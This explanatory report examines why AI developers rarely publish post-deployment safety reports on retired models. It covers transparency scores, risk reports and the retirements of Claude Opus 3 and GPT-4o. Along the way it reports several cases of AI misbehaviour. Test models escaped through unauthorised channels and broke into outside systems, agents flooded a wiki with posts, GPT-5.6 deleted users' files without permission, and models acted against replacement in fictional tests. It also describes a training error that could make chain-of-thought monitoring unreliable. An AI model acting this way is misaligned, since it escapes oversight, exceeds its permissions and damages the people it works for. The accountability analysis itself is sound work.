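# Missing safety reports on retired AI models and what they mean for accountability

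## What a post-deployment safety report is

A post-deployment safety report compares how an AI model behaved in real use, and what effects it had, with what its developer expected at release. Developers of large general-purpose models seldom publish one. They do publish a long safety document when a model comes out, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card and some other developers call a model card. It describes the tests the developer ran before launch, the dangers it looked for and the safeguards it added. When the developer withdraws the model, often within two years of release, it usually gives the public only a date and the name of a replacement.

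Claude Opus 4.5 is a typical case. On Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, its entry of 23 November 2026 consists of a retirement date (22 January 2027), a recommended replacement (Claude Opus 5.5) and a link to help programmers switch, with nothing on how the model behaved during its year in use. OpenAI keeps a similar table of shutdown dates, replacements and dates of notice. When OpenAI gives reasons, they are short. In an e-mail that a user copied to the company's developer forum as *Deprecation notice*, it said it was shutting down a batch of models to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". OpenAI also publishes safety documents on a page called *Deployment safety*. On 24 November 2026, all eight updates there were cards for new models or additions to existing cards, and none dealt with a model that OpenAI had withdrawn.

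The two kinds of document have different readers, which probably explains part of the gap. A system card is for people who want to know whether a model is safe to release, while a withdrawal notice is for customers whose software will stop working on a set date.

### The life of a hosted model

Most people use these models as a service. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, stored on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Users reach it through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back.

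The developer gives a model an identifier at release. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier, often including a date, as in claude-opus-4-5-20251101. An alias is a stable name, such as gpt-5-mini, that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The difference matters when someone needs to know which model produced an answer. In *Clarification needed*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot was shut down and, if so, which model it would point to. (OpenAI's list now gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for both.) A familiar name can also cover several models. OpenAI's list includes two snapshots of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, so a statement about "GPT-4o" may be true of only one of them.

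Between release and withdrawal, the developer can point an alias to a new snapshot, rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or adjust the filters around it. OpenAI announces many changes to its chat product in its *Model release notes*. A silent update is an undisclosed change that alters the system's behaviour.

Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired, and the model still works after it. Retirement is the point at which nobody can use the model any longer on a given service. Companies use different terms for these stages. OpenAI writes "shutdown" where Anthropic writes "retired". Anthropic uses "legacy" for a model that will get no more updates and may be deprecated later, while Amazon's cloud business AWS uses it for the final period before retirement, which lasts at least six months. According to Microsoft's *Model retirements*,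 some models on its Azure cloud skip deprecation and have only a retirement date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for its general models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

A developer can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI's list doesn't mention storage, but the company tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which would require keeping the weights past that date. Retirement in this sense hardly exists for models whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.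 Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that cloud companies, application makers and even private individuals can then run the model on their own hardware.

### Retired from one service, on sale at another

A model is retired from a particular service, so a "retired" model may still have paying users elsewhere. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers could use it inside Custom GPTs, their tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can still buy access to it through the API until January 2027. Retirement dates for Claude models also vary by service, because the cloud platforms that Anthropic does not operate set their own. The table combines the companies' schedules with AWS's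 *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from many developers.

| Model | Retired from | Still offered through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic's API, 21 July 2025 | Bedrock in Canada, until 27 November 2026 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | OpenAI's API, until 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's API, 5 August 2026 | Bedrock, until 8 January 2027 |
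| OpenAI o3 | ChatGPT, 26 August 2026 | OpenAI's API, until 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API, 30 November 2026 | Bedrock, until 8 April 2027 |

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap was sixteen months. Even a row's last date may not be final, because AWS lets a customer and a model's provider make private arrangements for after the official end date.

Any report "at retirement" therefore has to specify which retirement it means. A report from February 2026 on GPT-4o would have missed eleven months of use through the API. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also switched old conversations to newer models by default, so a single thread may contain answers from two models. Anyone who later reads a troubling exchange has to work out which model wrote it.

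### Five questions about one model

The idea of checking a risk forecast against later events is older than large AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes assessment after deployment as comparing real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for new risks. It cites a 2019 international standard on risk assessment that already emphasizes this comparison. For a single model, the assessment means answering five questions.

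1. Which version was in use, on which services, for how long and by how many people?
2. How often did it do the things that its developer had warned of at release?
3. What happened that the developer had not foreseen?
4. Which safeguards did the developer change during that time, and why?
5. What does the developer still not know?

Developers do release partial information about how many people use a model. In its January 2026 notice, OpenAI (2026) said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure supports the company's point that most people had moved on, but it is much less useful for judging how many people were exposed to the model, because OpenAI gave no total alongside it. For every hundred million daily users, 0.1% is a hundred thousand people. The figure also covers only the model's last phase in ChatGPT, when its use was presumably near its lowest.

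Measuring how often a model did what its developer had feared requires a field rate, the share of real conversations or tasks in which a given behaviour occurs. A system card cannot contain one for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Its test results are a poor substitute because they can overstate or understate the field rate, and neither rate can be calculated from the other. Testers often write prompts to provoke a behaviour, which raises the rate. They may also give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and so miss things it can do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of a developer's hostile test prompts and in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that field rate would still mean a thousand cases daily.

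Unforeseen events come to light mostly through incident reports, each describing one harmful or dangerous event. A collection of incident reports is not a post-deployment report, because voluntary databases tend to collect events that drew public attention, which may not be the most frequent or severe. Calculating an incident rate also requires data on how much the model was used.

A history of a model's safeguards would also be useful for other models. Many of the protections around current models are new, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that some have no sustained record under real conditions, so developers cannot vouch for them as engineers in older fields can for theirs. A withdrawn model supplies that record if someone writes down which protections failed and what replaced them. The question about what the developer still does not know matters because, if a developer reports few harms,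 readers need to know whether it looked at all its traffic or only at the part it could see.

### Who holds the information

How much of this a developer can see depends on its place in the supply chain. Stein and colleagues distinguish the company that develops a model, the host that runs it on its servers and the application developer that builds the product people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT. Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it. The language-teaching company Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4. Hosts and application developers both receive usage data, but customers expect hosts to keep it private, and the data is difficult to collect when hosting is spread across many small operators.

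They sort post-deployment information into three kinds and suggest data points for each, with the drawbacks.

| Kind of information | Usual source | Examples | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Model hosts | Number of users; volume of requests by industry or region; downtime | Coarse; can reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Application usage | Application developers | Purpose of requests; use of tools such as a web browser; anonymised chat logs, with consent | Privacy; users who know that they are sharing logs are not a fair sample |
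| Impacts and incidents | Often outside observation | Refused requests and closed accounts; reports of harm | A company may look less hard for misuse if it must report what it finds; details can help attackers |

Stein and colleagues argue that the value comes from combining the three types of data. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems. If there were also evidence that those systems treat applicants differently depending on their names, the combined data would indicate a risk of discrimination across a whole labour market. Their proposal is for governments, and it organises the data by type, not by model. National totals for AI use in hospitals, for instance, would help little in judging GPT-4o. A report on one model would also need every figure labelled with the model snapshot it came from.

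With such labels, the three kinds of information would largely establish who used a model, how often it misbehaved and what harm followed. Refusal counts and account closures would also give some idea of how well the safeguards worked. This information would not show why the developer changed a safeguard when it did and not three months earlier, or what it chose not to investigate. Outsiders can seldom establish such facts about a company's conduct unless the company discloses them.

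### Accountability and the written account

A post-deployment safety report serves accountability, a word people often use as little more than a term of praise. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition fits companies fairly well. For an AI developer, the forum could be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee, and Bovens also counts journalists. The consequences may be formal, such as fines, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They have to be possible, even if nobody imposes them.

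Transparency and responsiveness resemble accountability but fail this test. A safety report that a company chooses to put on its website, addressed to nobody in particular, is transparency, because publishing information does not by itself ensure that a forum will examine it. A public promise to write such a report, like the one Anthropic has made, comes closer, since Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, but somebody still has to be in a position to question the result. OpenAI was responsive when it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after paying users complained about losing it, but it did not have to justify its conduct to anyone.

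Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, with the actor answering after the fact. In a system card, a company can account for its testing and its decision to release the model, but not for the period of use, which has not yet begun.

The steps of the relationship depend on a written account to different degrees. Informing the forum depends on it most. An executive can testify in person, but nobody could describe a year of use by millions of people without compiled records. Questioning can begin without a written account, since a court can demand documents and a reporter can start from a single conversation that went wrong, but both are then limited to what they already suspect. A forum can also judge a single case from the evidence in that case. To judge whether a model did worse over its whole life than its developer had led people to expect, the forum needs rates, and the developer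 and the hosts hold the logs. Consequences depend on a written account least, because customers can leave and newspapers can condemn the developer after one incident, whether or not that is fair.

The written account matters more once a model is retired. While a model is on sale, outsiders can test it and check the developer's claims. After retirement they cannot, and Anthropic itself lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models. A developer that has kept the weights can run the tests again, but the weights do not record what users asked or what they did with the answers. Staff also leave, and Bovens remarks that the people who make an organisation's rules often go before it becomes obvious that the rules did not work. After that, there may be nobody left who can explain them.

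## What developers publish after a model is released

Developers publish a lot about their models after release, but they rarely organise it by model. A document may cover several groups of hackers, a sample of conversations, a single accident, or every model the company currently offers. Anyone who wants the history of one model has to piece it together from these documents, often without knowing which version a passage describes.

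A few documents come close to being exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, both already on sale. OpenAI added a supplement on sensitive conversations to GPT-5's system card, and in May 2026 it reported a mistake in how it had trained several released models. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and Anthropic's reports on models it retires probably come closest.

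### What thirteen developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions, called indicators, about what they make public. A developer gets a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. The research team asked 23 companies for information about their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven sent in their own reports, and the team compiled reports for six more, including Anthropic, from company websites, model cards and filings with regulators. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more material, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

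The team published its reasoning for each company. A point means the company disclosed something specific, whether or not the practice it disclosed is good. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, gives OpenAI no point for disclosing its largest public sources of training data, because the company disclosed nothing about them. The report does give OpenAI a point for explaining how website owners can keep its data-gathering software out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for a passage in the Claude 4 system card that lists the kinds of training data it used.

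Seven of the indicators concern monitoring after release:

- Does the developer run a public programme that rewards people for finding flaws in the model (a bug bounty)?
- Does it have a clear process through which outsiders can report flaws?
- Does it disclose its policy on legal action against outsiders who test the model in good faith?
- Does it disclose major security incidents involving the model?
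- Does it disclose incidents of misuse?
- Does it coordinate evaluations with government bodies?
- Can users send feedback, and does the developer summarise the main categories of what they send?

Another five indicators cover usage data, such as how much people use the model and where. Seven cover impact, including the products that rely on the model, the customers who use it and any assessment of its benefits. The table shows each developer's points.

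| Developer and model | All indicators (of 100) | Monitoring (of 7) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
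| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average the developers earned 43% of the points for monitoring, 29% for impact and 25% for usage data. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model.

Even these low scores probably make the companies look better than they should, because most of the monitoring indicators give credit for having a policy or an arrangement. A developer can earn points for a bug bounty, a reporting process and a promise not to sue researchers without publishing what the researchers found. The two indicators on incidents are harder to classify. Their short definitions concern whether the developer discloses incidents, but Wan and colleagues label both "reporting protocols".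 Only the indicator on feedback clearly requires developers to publish results, and a summary by category is enough to meet it.

OpenAI scored on only two indicators where Anthropic did not: the terms of its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting user data. The bug bounty accounts for its whole lead over Anthropic on monitoring. The data policy is its only point under usage data, so OpenAI earned no points there for information on how many people used o3, where they were or what they used it for.

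High scores need the same care. Wan and colleagues also give a point to a developer that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the company that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, both said they lacked key information from the companies using their models, so they may have earned some of their points for usage data this way. These admissions are useful, and more than most developers offer, but they don't show how the models behaved.

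None of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a developer compared the risks it expected with what happened in use. The index has separate questions about risk tests before release and incidents afterwards, so a company could score on both without comparing them.

The index is also a poor guide to whether reporting after release is improving. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the indicators were new, including the whole group on monitoring, and the team had made several others stricter. The fall in cooperation is easier to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. A search on 4 December 2026 found no later edition.

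### How far the gap extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic

The index covers one current model per company, and a retrospective on an old model would not have earned points on any of its indicators. The zeros in the table therefore don't prove that the other large developers publish nothing about models they have withdrawn. Whether Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek has ever published such a retrospective will remain unknown until someone searches each company's publications.

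Wan and colleagues found evidence that such searches can be unreliable. They had both staff and an AI agent look for disclosures by the six companies that submitted no report. On average, the agent found relevant material that staff had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that staff had found on eight. Its additional finds were mostly about what happens after a model's release, where information is scattered across many web pages. It found more material on 14 of these post-release indicators for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. Staff still had to check the finds, because some only looked relevant. A claim that a company has published nothing after release is therefore more likely to be wrong than a similar claim about its training data.

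The available evidence suggests that the other developers publish little. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists "No information found" for Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents. The company has said that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This would apply only in severe and rare cases, and the information would go to governments rather than the public.

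Some developers also publish release documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google significantly delayed the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which drew questions from British lawmakers, and that Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4. A missing release document makes a later assessment harder to write because there are fewer predictions to check against the model's record.

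### Which documents answer which questions

Based on examples from 2025 and 2026, the main kinds of documents developers publish after release answer the five questions about a model roughly as follows.

| Document | Versions and number of users | How often expected problems occurred | Unforeseen events | Changes to safeguards | What the developer does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card addendum or correction | Version, but not users | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
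| Threat report | Rarely | Number of cases, no rate | Yes, when attackers caused them | Mostly action against accounts | Rarely |
| Usage study | Kinds of use, seldom by version | No | Rarely | No | Limits of the sample |
| Incident write-up | Model involved, not always by name | No | Yes, usually one event | Yes | Sometimes |
| Risk report | List of models covered | No, a judgement of overall risk | Some | Some | Some |

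None of these documents regularly reports how often problems occur in actual use. Developers disclose the most about unforeseen events and the safeguards that followed, especially when an event was already public or involved another company. Several of the most detailed accounts are about models that the public could not use.

### Additions and corrections to system cards

The obvious place to look for news about an OpenAI model after its release is the company's *Deployment safety* page, which OpenAI says covers, among other things, how deployed models perform in evaluations. Those are tests and don't necessarily reflect ordinary use. The page's list of 24 November 2026 included a 29 October update to the system card for GPT-6 Luna and an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Judging by its title, the addendum was about a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. An addendum like this is a release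 document for a newer model, filed under an older model's name. It helps readers identify which version they are dealing with, but it doesn't complete the record of the older version.

The supplement on sensitive conversations in GPT-5 is more relevant. Wan and colleagues cite it as an example of OpenAI disclosing significantly more than Anthropic about how a deployed model affects users' mental health. It is attached to that model's card and covers a harm that arises in long, private conversations and that tests before release can easily miss. A developer could cover other harms in the same format simply by adding to the card until the model is retired.

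OpenAI has also corrected the record on released models. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a post in an online community, the company disclosed on 7 May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training. They were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of harmful intent. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI said it had found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

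The post is a second-hand and rather enthusiastic summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. If it is accurate, OpenAI's correction had several features of a good retrospective. OpenAI identified the versions, admitted an error it had not known about at release, and reported what it found when it checked for damage. But the correction addressed an error in training and did not describe how the models had behaved for their users.

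### Threat reports

A threat report describes how criminals, spies or propagandists have tried to use a company's models and what the company did about it. OpenAI released one on 7 October 2025 that covered cyberattacks, scams and influence operations linked to governments, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Russian-language groups, for instance, had tried to refine parts of their malicious software, including tools for controlling other people's computers and stealing their passwords. OpenAI found that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google report on the misuse of generative AI.

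These reports contain evidence about models in use, which makes them more informative than a bug bounty policy. But they count networks, which makes it hard to judge a particular model from them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* gives OpenAI's total as more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network may be a handful of accounts or a large operation, and it may have used several models over those twenty months. The total also includes only what OpenAI detected, so it could rise because misuse increased, detection improved, or more people used the service.

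The focus on hostile users also leaves out harm to ordinary ones. Gizmodo noted that the October report came amid growing concern about chatbots' psychological effects, after several users that year had reportedly harmed themselves or killed others following conversations with AI models. Such cases may involve no attacker, so a threat report could be accurate and still omit the most serious thing a model did.

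Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI had become less open about how it enforces its own rules. The GPT-4 system card explained how the company combined software and human reviewers to detect violations, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. The o3 card gave much less detail. OpenAI does publish other reports on requests for user data, content moderation and child safety, but these aren't necessarily organized by model. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, for example, belongs to a report under the European Union's law on online services that covers January to December 2025, which doesn't match the life of any one model.

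### Usage studies

Usage studies describe what most people do with a model most of the time. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area because in 2024 it released findings from one million consumer conversations, and in 2025 it released an analysis of the economic tasks people use Claude for. The findings came from Clio, Anthropic's system for sorting conversations into anonymised categories, and the analysis came from its Economic Index. These studies probably explain much of Anthropic's lead over the other large developers in the usage column of the table.

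The research was designed to answer a different question than a retrospective would. An economist wants to know whether people use Claude to write software or draft letters, and doesn't usually need to know which model snapshot they used. Finding that some share of conversations concerned health would show how many people might be exposed to bad medical advice, but someone would still have to check how often the advice was bad.

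*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, draws on more than 70 examples of how organisations collect and record information about models' effects. It recommends sharing usage by region, sector and purpose, total time spent in conversation, and information on the applications built on a model. It also recommends research on social effects, such as effects on employment. Developers therefore have many examples to follow. A company that already sorts a million conversations by topic could presumably also sort them by model version and count the cases in which a model did something its system card had warned of.

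### Incident write-ups

In August 2026 OpenAI published a full technical report on an incident in which its models broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during cybersecurity tests of several models with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and then entered the outside systems. In its summary, OpenAI attributed the incident primarily to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. External advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI validate its understanding of events.

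The report contains far more information about what went wrong and what the company changed than a withdrawal notice does. But the model mainly responsible was one that no customer had used, running under conditions that no customer would have had, so the report cannot show how often a released model does anything similar.

A month earlier, OpenAI had described a series of incidents that led it to pause internal use of another new model. It turned the failures it had observed into tests that resembled the long tasks the model was doing, and reported that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. OpenAI had checked whether its tests predicted behaviour in practice, as a post-deployment safety report is supposed to do, and rebuilt them when they did not. It had good access to the evidence because the users were its own employees. Doing the same for a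 public model would be harder, but the July account suggests that the results would be useful for the next model as well.

Developers don't publish every incident. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

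OpenAI explained that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualified this by noting that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to people, property or the environment within fifteen. Those reports go to the authorities, not the public. A dormant wiki full of machine-written posts also doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so OpenAI had a point. The episode suggests that incident reports will be least complete for odd behaviour that hurts nobody, and such behaviour may be the earliest warning a developer gets.

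The first record of a problem with a public model may come from outside the company that developed it. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in an international database of AI incidents. According to the entry, several developers reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, and OpenAI had warned of possible risks beforehand. The description was generated by AI from press coverage, so its claims still need to be verified. It also gives no figures for calculating how often such deletions occurred.

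Companies have begun to include reporting in their internal rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally and a chapter on reports about models. None of its seven chapter titles refers to model retirement.

### Risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the most regular documents published after release. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, took effect in February 2026 and requires a report every three to six months. Each report must cover all models that Anthropic has publicly deployed at the time and any internal models that it judges to pose significant additional risks.

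Anthropic tried out the idea in 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. It concluded that the risk from using these models, inside the company or outside it, was very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw drafts and published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025. Anthropic's report is close to an exception to the general pattern, because it covered two named models in public use and was critically reviewed by an outside organization. But it focused on whether the models could contribute to a future catastrophe. A retrospective would also cover what they had already done, including the many harms well short of catastrophe. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 from its own API about nine months after METR's review.

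In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), METR accepted the conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk of AI automating research and development was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including the results of its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also suggested that Anthropic improve the staff surveys used in the report by getting larger samples and more detailed answers.

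The absence of reports is usually weak evidence that something did not happen, since nobody has to report it. The evidence is stronger here because automating a whole field of research would be difficult to keep quiet. It would be much weaker for a subtle harm, such as a tendency to flatter vulnerable users.

Later risk reports have included more about Anthropic's own mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists several from the August 2026 edition, including training directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. That edition contains information found in no system card, and it refers to two internal models that Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely or release.

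The policy's scope is nevertheless badly suited to retired models. A report must cover the models publicly deployed when it is published, so Anthropic can leave a model out of the next report once the model is withdrawn, which is when the record of its use is complete. The company may include extra models voluntarily, but the policy's section on scope and timing doesn't require a final entry.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

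Even for current models, outsiders have had trouble working out when Anthropic is required to publish safety documents. The clearest case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered to selected organisations for finding security flaws in important software. Anthropic published an assessment of the model's risks the same day, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online forum post, argues that this was probably too late.

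Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how a new model changes its risk analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

The author thought the case on public deployment was the stronger of the two. In its system card for Mythos, Anthropic had cited the public deployment rule to explain why it was publishing a risk discussion, but the public still could not use the model. Anthropic had given access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations, and its announcement said that many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. If the release of 7 April was a public deployment, the author argued, it is hard to see why the earlier release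 to companies such as Microsoft and Google was not one too.

A commenter objected that "public deployment" would naturally mean access for ordinary members of the public, which had not happened. On this view, the wording in the system card was probably an oversight, perhaps copied from an earlier card or written when Anthropic still planned a general release. Others replied that Anthropic seemed to have treated the release as public. One of them complained that the company repeatedly implied a commitment, then retreated to a narrower reading when people held it to the commitment.

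The 30-day rule is harder to apply. The policy set no date by which Anthropic had to determine whether a model posed significant additional risks. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February. If it had determined that day that the model posed such risks, its deadline would have been 25 March. Publication on 7 April met the rule only if Anthropic determined this after 8 March or never did. Its published assessment was that the overall risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers disagreed about whether such an increase is "significant". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which thought Anthropic had violated the rule, but the author disagreed with much of its reasoning and left the question open.

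On the evidence in the post, the complaint about the early partners is fairly persuasive, but the one about the 30 days is not. The author worried that a company unable to follow its own checklist on an easy point might also fail on a difficult one, but didn't think the delay itself had made a catastrophe much more likely. The post ends by suggesting fixes, including a definition of public deployment and a requirement to assess a model before staff begin using it.

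Neither the post nor its comments include a reply from Anthropic. In a reply, the company could say when, if ever, it decided that Mythos posed a significant additional risk, which outsiders have no way to determine.

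## The retirements of Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Neither company appears to have published a post-deployment safety report on its model. Anthropic had promised one, and it did release excerpts from an interview with the model. OpenAI made no such promise when it withdrew GPT-4o, but much of that model's history is public through OpenAI's own explanations, leaks to newspapers, lawsuits and the work of state attorneys general.

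### What Anthropic promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised that when it deprecates a model, it will "produce a post-deployment report that we will preserve" with the weights. Anthropic did not commit to publishing the report or showing it to a regulator or outside reviewer, so it could keep this promise without anyone outside the company knowing.

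The planned report has two parts. For the first, Anthropic interviews the model in one or more special sessions about its development, use and deployment and records the answers, looking especially for preferences about how the company should build and use later models. Anthropic does not commit to acting on those preferences. The second part is Anthropic's "own analysis and interpretation of the model's deployment". This analysis could answer the five questions about a model's record, but Anthropic gave it a single phrase and spent most of a paragraph on the interview. The company did not specify what it would measure, which services it would cover or whether it would revisit the system card's predictions. It did call the reports "bookends" to its pre-release assessments, which suggests that it has some comparison in mind.

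Anthropic's reasons for the policy help to explain the emphasis on interviews. It listed four drawbacks of retiring models:

- In fictional tests, some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can learn less about past models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative of the four.

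Informing the public about what a model did in use is not on the list.

The report's timing is also a problem, because Anthropic promised it for when a model is deprecated, not when it is retired. Anthropic deprecated Opus 3 on 30 June 2025, so a report finished that day would have missed the last six months of general use. For more recent models, it would miss about two months.

Anthropic had already tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the common name for the October 2024 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page for those users. Its announcement included no findings about how Sonnet 3.6 had behaved during its year in use.

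### What Anthropic released about Claude Opus 3

Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic described the outcome in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, dated 25 February 2026 in a mirrored copy. The post contains a few short quotations from the interviews and two decisions that Anthropic based on them or on the model's popularity.

The first decision was to keep Opus 3 available to all paying users of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, and to developers who ask for it. Its retirement was unusual because it left general sale to developers but stayed in the chat product, the reverse of what happened to GPT-4o. Outsiders can still test Opus 3 to check Anthropic's claims about it, which they cannot do with most retired models. Anthropic made no similar commitment for other models, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly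 in proportion to their number.

Second, Anthropic decided to give Opus 3 a newsletter, *Claude's Corner*. In the interviews, the model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic suggested a blog. Staff would post an essay each week for at least three months. They would review the essays but not edit them, and would need a strong reason to block one.

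Anthropic reported little about how the model was used. It called Opus 3 its most aligned model at the time of release in March 2024 and praised its honesty, emotional sensitivity and taste for philosophical monologues. These are impressions, and the post gives no count of users, misuse cases, complaints or failures. But Anthropic mentioned in passing that its interviewers had told Opus 3 about its deployment and how users had responded, so the company must have compiled at least some account of the model's use. It did not publish that account, only part of the model's reply, which expressed hope that insights from its development and deployment would help to build better systems.

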